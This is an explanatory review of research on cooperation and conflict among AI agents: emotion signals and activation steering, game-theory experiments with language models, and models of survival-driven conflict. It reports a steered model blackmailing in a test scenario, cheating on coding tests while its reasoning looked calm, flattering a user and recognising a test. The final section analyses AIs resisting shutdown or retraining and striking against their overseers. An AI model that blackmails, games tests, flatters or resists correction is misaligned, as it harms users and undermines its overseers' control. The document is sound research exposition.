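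The network changed the outcome. On a grid of 900 agents that each played only four neighbours, social guilt dominated for fines from about 1 to 8 when checking cost 0 or 0.1. Cooperators form clusters on the grid, and defectors can interact only with those at the edges. Non-social guilt could also survive on the grid, and it became common in networks of 1,000 agents where a few were very well connected and cooperation brought a benefit of 4. At that higher benefit, however, guiltless cooperators dominated the grid over a wide range of costs. Agents may therefore not need guilt if cooperation is valuable enough and they keep the same neighbours.

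The simulation supports the claim that a fine can serve the same function as a feeling, but it makes the recognition problem easy. Agents can give up some of their payoff to learn the truth about a partner, and no agent fakes guilt without taking the fine. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock points out that a present-day chatbot gives up basically nothing by apologising, and that a badly aligned AI could feign remorse and then offend again. An agent could make its guilt believable by handing over something of value, such as a deposit that it loses if it defects. The deposit itself would then give its partner a reason to trust it, and calling this guilt would add little. Science News also notes that the simulation modelled only whether guilt could spread once some agents had it, not how it would first arise.

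### Showing emotions to language models

Language models complicate this, because they have learned from human text what guilt and anger look like. They may respond to signs of emotion in others, in which case those signs would have some of the effect they have between people.

The experiment by de Melo and colleagues tested this directly. After each round, the model saw a picture of its partner's face. "Cooperative" partners showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, while "competitive" ones did the reverse. Both looked angry if the model had exploited them. The faces had no captions, so the model had to interpret them.

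The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated on average 54.6% of the time with partners that showed cooperative emotions and 43.6% with those that showed competitive ones. Emotion had no overall effect on the newer models, which reason at length before answering. They responded to the partner's conduct instead, cooperating 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones. In one explanation, Claude 4.6 wrote that the partner's regretful face was encouraging but that the defection still had to be punished. This is consistent with the cooperation rates, though such explanations aren't always reliable.

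This is a sensible response to a signal that takes no effort to send. The emotion on a partner's face still affected what the newer models expected the partner to do, and it could affect their choices when the other evidence was mixed. The change can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the newer models also differ in their training and size.

### Changing emotions inside the model

Other experiments try to put the model itself into something like an emotional state. The simple way is to tell it to feel angry or to add an emotional sentence to the prompt. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, consider this a poor stand-in for how emotional information reaches an agent in practice, so they used "activation steering" instead. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read descriptions of events that make people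 angry, happy or afraid, and identified the direction in that activity associated with each emotion. They then added that direction while the model made decisions drawn from several kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma.

Steering changed the small models' choices, but seldom in a consistently human way. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen2.5-0.5B's choices moved by 45% of the possible range when it answered without reasoning first, but the net movement in the direction predicted by research on people was only 7%. Gemma-3-4B's choices moved by 39%, with a net movement of about 1% in that direction.

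The larger figures are weaker evidence for an effect of emotion than they seem, because the team also steered with random directions unrelated to emotion, and these changed choices just as much. For Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over the games with reasoning switched on, random directions changed 29% of choices and emotional ones 28%. Only the small net movement in the human direction, 7% with emotional steering and less than 1% with random steering, looks specific to emotion. Reasoning increased the effect in 18 of 23 models, but this may mostly reflect sensitivity to steering of any kind. An agent whose choices shift this much when steered isn't a reliable partner, but emotion may not be the reason.

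The clearest effects come from a much larger model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion representations they had found in it. One test was a variant of the 2025 blackmail scenario. They ran it on an earlier version of the model, because the final one recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone.

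| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm", or away from "desperate" | 0% |

Steering forces the model into a state it might not reach by itself. Even without steering, though, the "desperate" representation tended to be more active on the versions of the scenario that produced more blackmail. In programming tasks whose tests no proper solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the team suppressed desperation and in about 70% when they amplified it.

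Anger is the most interesting case for Schelling's theory because blackmail is a threat. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made it less common, because the model told the whole company about the affair at once and had nothing left to threaten with. The house seller's anger is useful because it depends on what the buyer does next, whereas the model's intense anger no longer depended on what anyone did. Reducing nervousness also led to more blackmail, and the model's reasoning contained fewer moral reservations. This resembles the restraining role Frank gives guilt, though nervousness is a different emotion.

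Steering the model towards pleasant emotions didn't consistently make it more trustworthy. Steering towards "happy" reduced blackmail, but so did steering towards "sad", and steering towards "loving" made the model more inclined to flatter. When a user claimed to paint events before they happened, the unsteered model politely offered other explanations, while the model steered towards "loving" spoke of the user's gift. These tests measure misconduct towards people, not cooperation between agents, so they can't show whether a model with more guilt would be a better partner in a prisoner's dilemma.

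Current evidence suggests that a language model's emotions would make poor commitment devices in their present form. Guilt can hold someone to a promise only if it lasts until the promise falls due. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model's emotion representations mostly track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and they saw no sign of a lasting emotional state in its activity. The model can recover the mood from earlier text, but an agent that starts a new session without that text cannot. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* likewise finds that the representations alter output without reorganising attention and motivation as human emotions do. The agent's partner would also need to see the emotion, but in one programming task a model steered towards desperation cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

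## Do artificial agents cooperate more or less than people?

In standard games with only points at stake, some artificial agents cooperate far more than people do and others hardly cooperate at all. The result depends on the agent's design, the game and, for language models, a few words in the prompt. High cooperation isn't always a good sign, because some models keep contributing to a shared pool when this helps nobody.

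### A learning algorithm that kept its word

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), one of the most careful comparisons with people, predates today's chatbots. It first had 25 existing algorithms play each other in a wide range of two-player games, each repeated for 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. A generous form of tit for tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full range of games. Only one algorithm, S++, ranked first or second on all six of the study's measures at every game length.

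Before play begins, S++ uses the game's payoffs to generate a set of strategies. Some stick to a compromise, such as cooperating every round or taking turns at the higher payoff. Others offer the same compromise but punish a partner that departs from it, until the partner has gained nothing by doing so. S++ also keeps an "aspiration level", a running estimate of the average payoff it can achieve. It drops any strategy that can't reach that level, picks one of the rest and follows it for several rounds. Then it moves the level towards the payoff it received. In the prisoner's dilemma, an aspiration level near 3 rules out strategies that can yield only the 1 point from mutual defection.

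Two copies of S++ soon learned to cooperate. With people, S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds across four games, but people didn't cooperate consistently with one another either. The team suspected that the lack of conversation was limiting cooperation, so it built S#, a version that could send and respond to nonbinding messages from a fixed list of proposals, threats and praise. S# chose messages that matched the strategy it was following, and gave less weight to a partner's proposals the more often the partner failed to act on them.

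In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated as often without messages as the other pairs did with messages, and cooperated even more when they could send them. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* points out that S# without messages often fails with people even though it does well with similar machines.

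Crandall and colleagues attribute the machines' advantage to two habits, which they call loyalty and honesty. Once cooperation was established, S# rarely broke it, whereas many people did and nearly always lost points as a result. Many people also broke promises in their messages, while S# usually did what it had said it would do. The researchers estimated that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, two people would have cooperated almost as often as two copies of S#, assuming nothing else about the players' behaviour changed.

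S# has nothing like guilt or anger, but it kept most of its promises because its messages described what it was about to do. It also sent more threats and hostile messages than people did. Its designers built in the honesty, but another program could have used the same list of messages to lie.

### Generous models and calculating models

Language models often cooperate in these games without being designed to. In an early test by Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas, nearly double the human rate according to *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025).

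The results changed with "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from three companies in several games, with 100 trials per model and game. In one of them, a public goods game, each of four players either keeps some points or puts them into a pool, which doubles and is then shared equally. A player gets back only half of what it puts in, so keeping the points is better for the individual, but everyone doubles their points if all contribute.

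| Model | Reasons at length | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | Yes | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0% | 0% |

Groups of four then played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, which means benefiting from the pool without contributing to it. But GPT-4o contributed less and less in response, so groups earned less the more copies of o1 they contained, and o1 itself earned less than it would have in a group where everyone contributed.

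*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pool, which was multiplied by 1.6. Agents could also choose each round to join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, compared with 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B, 13.7 for GPT-4o and 5.4 for the reasoning model o1-mini. Most of the model averages come from five runs, so small differences between models mean little.

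People and models also enforced cooperation differently. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model used more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. A group that relies on rewards may do well only while all its members respond to them.

### Paying when there is nothing to protect

A model that contributes a lot may be responding to the situation, or it may contribute the same amount whatever happens. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, distinguished between these possibilities in 3,950 games with five more recent models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each. A game lasts ten rounds, and every round each player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. If their payments add up to at least 120 units, the group has met its target and everyone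 keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

If every player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect 40 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so on average the group does better by meeting the target if the risk is higher than that and by paying nothing if it is lower. In the original experiment, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at a 10% risk.

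Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though contributing then only wastes units. The table shows average contributions at zero risk, first with the standard prompt and then with a neutrally worded one that told each player only its own cash mattered.

| Model | Standard prompt | Selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|
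| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Neutral wording without the selfish goal made little difference, so the goal must have mattered. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at a 10% risk to paying an equal share at 90%. A very cautious player might reasonably pay in at a 10% risk, but caution can't explain paying in when there is no risk.

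In separate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy would earn more and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

Success rates hide this kind of failure. Groups of Gemini and groups of Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok kept contributing after the pool was full and lost 80% of what it could have earned. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. A model that always succeeds with copies of itself can still fail when one member of the group is a different model. Groups of five copies of Gemini and one copy of Qwen reached the target in 11 of 30 games.

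### Cooperation that the prompt asks for

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, and each agent's share was proportional to its bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, both bid 0.5 at equilibrium, and each gets half the resource for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the net gain rises to 0.9.

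Agents prompted to maximise their profit in the current round reached the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over many rounds changed their behaviour only slowly. The agents that moved close to the best joint result had a prompt that explained the benefit of lower bids, suggested a low bid as a signal and recommended punishing a partner that exploited it. The bidding experiment is better evidence that agents can follow good advice than that they tend to cooperate if given the opportunity, which is what Yao and colleagues conclude.

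Their other game was a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With the numbers used, two firms that each maximise their own profit produce 5 units apiece, but both earn more if they each produce 3.75. In one run, both agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent overproduce, the other responded by raising its own output, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut back. Cooperation weakened as the end approached, and in the final round an agent maximised its own profit. This agent was responding to incentives, unlike most of those in the collective-risk game. However, this kind of cooperation between sellers is a cartel, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

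Competition between groups might also encourage cooperation. One theory about people holds that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either alone. Tonini and Galke tested this on three small language models in a prisoner's dilemma that gave the moves neutral names, "action_a" and "action_b". Six copies of a model formed two teams of three, and the researchers ran each condition five times. Qwen3 14B cooperated in 22% of rounds with repeated play alone, 23% with rival teams alone and 32% with both. For Phi-4, the figures were 21%, 13% and 43%. The third model, Cogito 14B, cooperated most with rival teams alone, at 59%, but it also had the weakest understanding of the game.

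A shared team goal may explain the increase for Qwen and Phi-4. In the rival-teams condition, agents met only members of the other team. In the combined condition they also met teammates, and the prompt told them to seek a high group score as well as a high personal one. Mutual cooperation between teammates adds 6 points to the group score, a single defection adds 5 and mutual defection adds 2. Cooperating is therefore better for the team whatever the teammate does, so by group score the match is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The increase came mainly from these matches. Cooperation also rose on the first move, when the opponent's identity was hidden, but the shared goal could also explain this because two of each agent's five possible opponents were teammates. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of a shared goal.

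### Calculation, a textbook answer or a missing goal

In a public goods game, David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster were more likely to contribute. They concluded that cooperation is intuitive and that reflection makes people more selfish, though other researchers dispute this interpretation. The most direct evidence on reflection in language models comes from changing how one model answers rather than comparing different models. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered in one step and 33% when it worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

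But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The longer procedure may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as more room to calculate.

Other results count against a general rule that reasoning reduces giving. DeepSeek-V3 did not reason at length, yet it defected in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas. The newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested nearly always cooperated with generous partners in a repeated game. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6 at higher reasoning settings, although the last figure comes from a single run. Despite giving more, the agents in that run earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Only punishment can push the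 average that low in this game.

The number of rounds explains part of this, since a calculating agent should look greedy in one-round games and more cooperative in repeated ones. o1 cooperated little over ten rounds, but it was told only that future interactions were uncertain, so its result is less of an exception than it seems.

Models might instead recognise a famous game and give the standard answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents whose contributions declined appealed to equilibrium play 32 percentage points more often than cooperative agents did. That fits recognition, but an agent that worked out the answer for itself might say the same. Wording matters for some models, since the ones that cooperated under the label "Cooperate" became erratic when the label was "Circle". But when Guzman Piedrahita's team retold its game as a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.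 Removing the game's name and moral language from the collective-risk prompt also left most contributions unchanged. Models can recognise a game's structure without its name, so these tests don't rule recognition out, but they show that familiar words aren't the whole explanation.

A third possibility is that the models fill in a missing goal. Several of these prompts list the payoffs without stating the player's goal. A model that answers quickly may default to a fair share, while one that reasons at length may assume it should maximise its own payoff. This would explain the "self-interest" step in GPT-4o's reasoning and the drop in contributions when the collective-risk prompt stated a selfish goal, but DeepSeek-V3 and Grok don't fit the pattern. A better test would give reasoning and non-reasoning models the same explicit goal, selfish in some runs and shared in others. If the gap between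 them disappeared, it would come from the goals they assume rather than from reasoning itself.

### What the games can say about more capable agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help much. Simple games don't resemble the situations in which advanced agents will meet, but in complicated games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general skill. The classic games are also in the training data, and a model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Strategically unimportant details can also change the result. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the collective-risk experiment, found that the language of the prompt, English or Vietnamese, sometimes mattered as much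 as the choice of model.

The foundation's most serious objection is that current agents don't pursue goals consistently. If an agent cooperates because it hasn't worked out how to exploit its partner, it may stop cooperating as it becomes more capable. The collective-risk results support this concern, because most of those models kept contributing even where they could identify contributing as unprofitable. The concern applies less well to the Cournot agents, which retaliated, forgave and took advantage of the last round.

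The proposed alternative is to study separate properties of agents, measuring whether an agent has each property and how that property changes the way agents interact. The foundation's list, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, includes how much an agent values the future, whether it keeps commitments at a cost to itself and how easily others can exploit it. The list also separates the ability to deceive from the tendency to do so. Another item is a preference for ending up better off than others, which would give an agent a reason to weaken a rival even if it gained no points.

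The S# study contains a small example of this approach. It picked out honesty and loyalty and estimated how much each would add to cooperation between people. The difficulty is choosing the right properties. The foundation acknowledges that earlier results could lose their value if the list leaves out an important property or defines one badly.

Simulated games would still be useful for testing predictions. If researchers know that a group of agents keeps its promises but is easy to exploit, they can predict how the group will fare when a free-rider joins, and then run the game to check. A toy game can also refute a general claim. The results for o1 show that better reasoning doesn't automatically make a model more cooperative, though researchers can't use them to predict how often a future agent will cooperate when it has more to lose than points.

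## When does wanting to survive help cooperation, and when does it cause conflict?

When a game can end an agent's operation, whether wanting to survive makes the agent a better partner depends largely on what happens to the loser. An agent that expects a long future has a good reason to cooperate if the loser can return and retaliate, but the same expectation can be a reason to attack if the loser is permanently eliminated.

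### How much future cooperation needs

Suppose both server agents play grim trigger, so that a single lockout ends their cooperation for ever. Let δ be the discount factor. An agent that always shares gets 3 a night, and each night counts δ times as much as the one before. The total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that locks the other out gets 5 tonight and 1 on every later night, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good when

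3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At 0.5, all the later nights together count exactly as much as tonight. Defecting gains 2 points tonight and loses 2 on each later night, so the gain and loss cancel out. Above 0.5, the loss is larger.

Retaliation within the game can't lower the threshold further, because the worst one agent can do to the other is lock it out every night. Tit for tat is more forgiving, so a rival can exploit it by alternating, which earns 5 points one night and 0 the next. Two nights of sharing earn 3 + 3δ, so sharing beats alternating only if δ is at least two-thirds.

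The discount factor, δ, is patience multiplied by the chance of another round. An agent that values tomorrow's points at 0.95 of today's and has a 0.9 chance of another round has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is easily high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If the operator's plans cut that chance to 0.5, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The agent now does better by defecting, although it is as patient as before.

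The next round takes place only if both agents are still running, so each agent's willingness to cooperate also depends on the other's chance of surviving. If each has an independent 0.9 chance of surviving the night, the chance that both do is 0.81 and δ is about 0.77. An agent that persuades the operator to keep both programs running therefore gives its partner, as well as itself, more reason to share. In this setting, self-preservation supports cooperation as long as it doesn't harm the partner.

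A known last round undoes this cooperation, because agents who expect no cooperation on the final night have no reason to cooperate the night before, and so on back to the first. This happens even in a long game if the agents know when it will end. If there is always a 0.9 chance of another night, the game lasts ten nights on average and cooperation can hold throughout. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* reports that the economist Pedro Dal Bó tested this on people by comparing prisoner's dilemmas of known length with ones of uncertain length but the same average length. He found that the chance of meeting again raised cooperation, beyond any effect of playing more rounds.

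### Three agents without a fear of death

"An agent without a fear of death" could describe at least three designs, and they respond differently to a threat of removal.

An agent that cares only about the current round (δ = 0) locks its partner out every night, and threatening to delete it tomorrow doesn't change its behavior. An operator could easily switch it off because it has no reason to resist, but other agents cannot deter it.

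Another kind of agent values its payoffs for as long as it lasts but loses nothing extra when it is deleted. It is quite easy to deter. Suppose the operator deletes any agent that locks out another. Defecting then brings 5 points tonight and nothing afterwards, so sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or when δ is at least 0.4. Deletion is a stronger deterrent than grim trigger because it takes away 3 points a night instead of 2. A fear of death would strengthen it further. If the agent also lost 2 points on the night after its deletion, the threshold would fall to about 0.31.

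A threat of removal can support cooperation only if removal depends on what the agent does. If the operator announces that it will delete the agent tomorrow whatever it does, the agent has no reason to share tonight.

A third design has a goal that outlasts the agent. An agent that runs simulations for a hospital, for example, may care about results that its successor will produce, so its own survival matters much less to it. With a patience of 0.95, it could share even on its last night, provided that its partner would hold the successor responsible for a lockout. If the successor starts with a clean record, the agent can take 5 points on its last night and the successor can still earn 3 a night. Threatening to abandon the hospital's project would deter this agent far more than threatening to replace it with an equally good system, since such a replacement would still pursue the goal. The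 instrumental reason to resist shutdown is weak in that case too. The agent might also accept its own deletion in a fight that secured the goal, so in some situations it is harder to deter than an agent that fears death.

### When the loser cannot come back

Economists and political scientists call the influence of later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future", and they usually expect it to help cooperation. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) showed in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* that it can also do harm. In their model of conflict over time, agents waste more when they value the future more, when resources can grow faster and when fighting is more effective. Agents in this model cannot settle, so the harm is what they spend on the contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) added the choice between fighting and settling, and found that fighting becomes more likely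 as the future matters more.

For example, suppose two agents split a resource worth 1 equally each round. Neither trusts the other, so each spends a = 0.05 a round guarding its half, which leaves it with 0.45. Either agent can start a fight instead, which destroys c = 0.4 of that round's resource. Both still spend a on guarding in that round. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything from then on and no longer needs a guard.

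Sharing for ever is worth 0.45/(1 − δ). In the round of the fight, an agent can expect half of the remaining 0.6, less 0.05 for guarding, which is 0.25. After that it has an even chance of receiving 1 in every round. Fighting therefore pays when

0.25 + 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.45/(1 − δ)

or, in general terms, when

δ > c/(c + 2a) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8

Each agent loses 0.2 on average from the fight, once. In peace, each loses 0.05 to guarding in every later round. At a δ of 0.8, those later rounds count as much as four present ones, so the total losses are equal. More patient agents give more weight to the later losses, so they prefer to fight.

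The agent with a δ of 0.855 reliably shares the server in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but does better by fighting in this game. With a δ of 0.475, it would lock its partner out of the server in the prisoner's dilemma but wouldn't fight in this game. A long future encourages fighting here because it makes victory more valuable, and the loser doesn't survive to retaliate.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, derive the same threshold in a more general model, where one side can also pay the other to keep the peace. Payments don't help above the threshold, because fighting leaves the two sides with more in total than sharing does. An enforceable agreement to stop guarding would help. With *a* at 0.01, the threshold rises to about 0.95, and with no guarding, fighting is never worthwhile. Without such an agreement, patience makes matters worse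 when agents can choose how heavily to arm. In their model, if a fight destroys half of the round's resource, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles what each side spends on arms.

The model assumes that nobody misjudges the odds, whereas many explanations of war rely on one side underestimating the other. McBride and Skaperdas point out that civil wars since 1945 have lasted over seven years on average, by which time both sides should know each other's strength. They suggest that the hope of lasting dominance helps keep such wars going. This is plausible, but wars have many causes, and their length alone doesn't show that this is one of them.

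They also tested the prediction in a laboratory with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students competed over a prize of 100 points a round. Each chose "split" or "flip", neutral names for settling and fighting. If both chose to split, each got 20 points a round, which was half the prize minus a fee of 30. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that. The students chose only once per match, and they knew the chance that each round would lead to another.

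With these numbers, the threshold is one-third. The table shows the expected points from each option and what happened.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from peace | Expected points from a fight | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that kept the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students fought much more often when another round was possible, as the model predicts. Raising the probability of another round from 0.5 to 0.75 made fighting far more profitable, but the change in how often students fought was not statistically significant. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that this is because some students were averse to risk. Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma, where a higher probability of another round led to more cooperation.

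The experiment is a fairly limited test, though. Above the threshold, both students in a pair were better off on average with a fight, so it mainly shows that most people can work out which option earns more points. Each student chose only once, so pairs couldn't build the trust that might have made guarding unnecessary. Losers only lost points in one match, so we can infer little from the results about how people or machines behave when the loser ceases to exist.

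### Fear of death and the first strike

The agents in the fight example lose their payoffs when they lose a fight, but they don't otherwise mind being eliminated. Now add a fear of death, a cost of K = 0.4 that an agent bears if it loses. With an even chance of losing, K takes 0.2 off the expected value of fighting, and the condition for a fight becomes

δ > (c + K)/(c + K + 2a) = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89

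K has the same effect as extra destruction. The agent with a δ of 0.855 would have fought without K but now prefers to share, which means fear of death has so far supported peace.

This changes if an agent improves its odds by striking first. Suppose the attacker wins 70% of the time and δ is 0.5, a value at which neither agent would start a fight at even odds. The table shows the total value of each outcome to an agent.

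| | No fear of death | K = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both share for ever | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The agent strikes first | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| The rival strikes first | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Even without fear of death, the advantage of surprise is enough to end the peace here, because striking first yields 1.07 and sharing yields only 0.90. Fear of death cuts the gain from an unprovoked attack from 0.17 to 0.05, but it raises the gain from striking before being struck from 0.64 to 0.80. An agent that is certain it will be attacked therefore has a stronger reason to strike first if it fears death.

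Which effect is larger depends on how likely the rival is to attack. If the agent strikes first, it has a 30% chance of being eliminated. If it waits, it has a 70% chance of being eliminated if the rival attacks and no chance if the rival doesn't. The two risks are equal when the chance of an attack is about 43%. Fear of elimination therefore makes the agent more likely to wait when the chance of an attack is lower than that, and more likely to strike when it is higher.

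Fear of death alone can make an agent attack. Suppose a fight would destroy all of that round's resource, δ is 0.3 and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will attack. The agent does better to wait if it has no fear of death, but with K at 1 it does better to attack, even though it expects to end up worse off than if both had shared. Each agent must also consider that its rival may be making the same calculation, so one agent's suspicion gives the other more reason to be suspicious.

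For the designer of an artificial agent, reducing this advantage of surprise may matter more than adjusting the agent's fear. A backup that the attacker can't reach might reduce it. If a deleted agent could be restored, the attacker wouldn't have the resource to itself forever, and the threat of retaliation could deter it again, as on the server.

### Rivals whose strength is changing

Agents may also fight because one of them is becoming stronger. Suppose one server agent will receive an upgrade next week. It would like to promise not to exploit its advantage, but the other agent can foresee that it will have a strong incentive to demand more after the upgrade. If fighting is an option, the other agent's best chance is to fight now.

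The political scientist James Fearon analysed conflict between a rising side and its rival as a commitment problem in 1995, and Robert Powell took up the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Both sides would prefer a deal in which the rising side stays moderate, but nothing binds the rising side to keep it. They can therefore fail to agree even when each knows the other's strength exactly.

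In Tingley's worked example of Fearon's model, two sides divide a resource of 1 each round, and the rising side proposes the division. The declining side can reject the offer, which triggers a contest that takes 0.2 from each side and gives the winner everything from then on. The rising side would have a 30% chance of winning a contest in the first round and a 70% chance in any later round.

With a 0.7 chance of each further round, the resource is worth about 3.33 in total. By fighting at once, the declining side can expect 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2, or about 2.13. Suppose the rising side offers it the whole resource in the first round to avoid a fight. From the second round on, the rising side, now stronger, will offer only 0.24 a round, just enough to prevent a fight. Accepting peace would therefore give the declining side a total of about 1.56, which is less than the 2.13 it expects from fighting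 at once, so it fights.

With a 0.3 chance of each further round, fighting is worth only 0.80, and any first-round offer of about 0.73 or more is worth accepting, because the declining side will probably never reach the rounds in which it would be weak. As in the fight over guarded shares, a longer future leads to conflict, but for a different reason. McBride and Skaperdas's two sides are identical and fight to avoid the continuing cost of guarding. Fearon's model has no guarding, and the two sides could avoid the fight if the rising side could borrow against its future gains and pay enough in advance.

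Tingley had 72 students play this game for money, half with a low chance of another round and half with a high chance. Each student played every other participant in their session twice. In theory, the declining side should reject every first-round offer when another round is likely and accept any adequate offer when it is unlikely. The actual difference between the two groups was much smaller.

| First-round offers rejected | 0.3 chance of another round | 0.7 chance of another round |
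|---|---|---|
| All offers, both repetitions | 53% | 58% |
| All offers, second repetition | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, both repetitions | 31% | 53% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), and the second is suggestive at best (p = 0.08). But the comparison across all offers isn't quite a fair test of the theory. Students in the short game offered only 0.56 on average at first and 0.63 later, well below 0.73, so the declining side had good reason to reject many of those offers. They also offered less than students in the long game did, which hid part of the effect. Among offers of at least 0.7, the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Tingley's results therefore support the direction of the prediction but not its all-or-nothing form.

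A declining agent that fears death risks elimination if it fights now, but if it waits, it will face a stronger rival that may attack later. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, took both sides at different times. He once held that no government that saw war as inevitable would let the enemy choose when to start it. Later, in a remark that Tingley quotes, he compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

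### Humans and AIs as the two players

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to people and future AI systems. It considers AIs of roughly human-level ability that can plan strategically and have goals somewhat different from their owners'. These AIs would be too capable for people to control reliably, but not powerful enough to defeat humanity without risk.

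In the model, humans are one player and AIs are the other. Each can "ignore" the other and pursue its own goals, or "attack" and try to disempower the other permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
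| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma from the server with every payoff multiplied by a thousand, except that a successful attack ends the game, so the victim can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law creates these incentives. An AI is its owner's property, and a company gains by replacing it with one whose goals better match the company's own. If the AI resists, the state will side with the company. The AI therefore has a reason to disable everyone who might intervene, and people have a reason to act before it can. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

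They concede that other games, such as an assurance game, might describe the situation better, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. The conclusion that conflict is the default therefore depends on the assumed payoffs. For instance, an AI that accepts replacement because a successor will serve its goal equally well would lose much less than the payoffs in the table imply.

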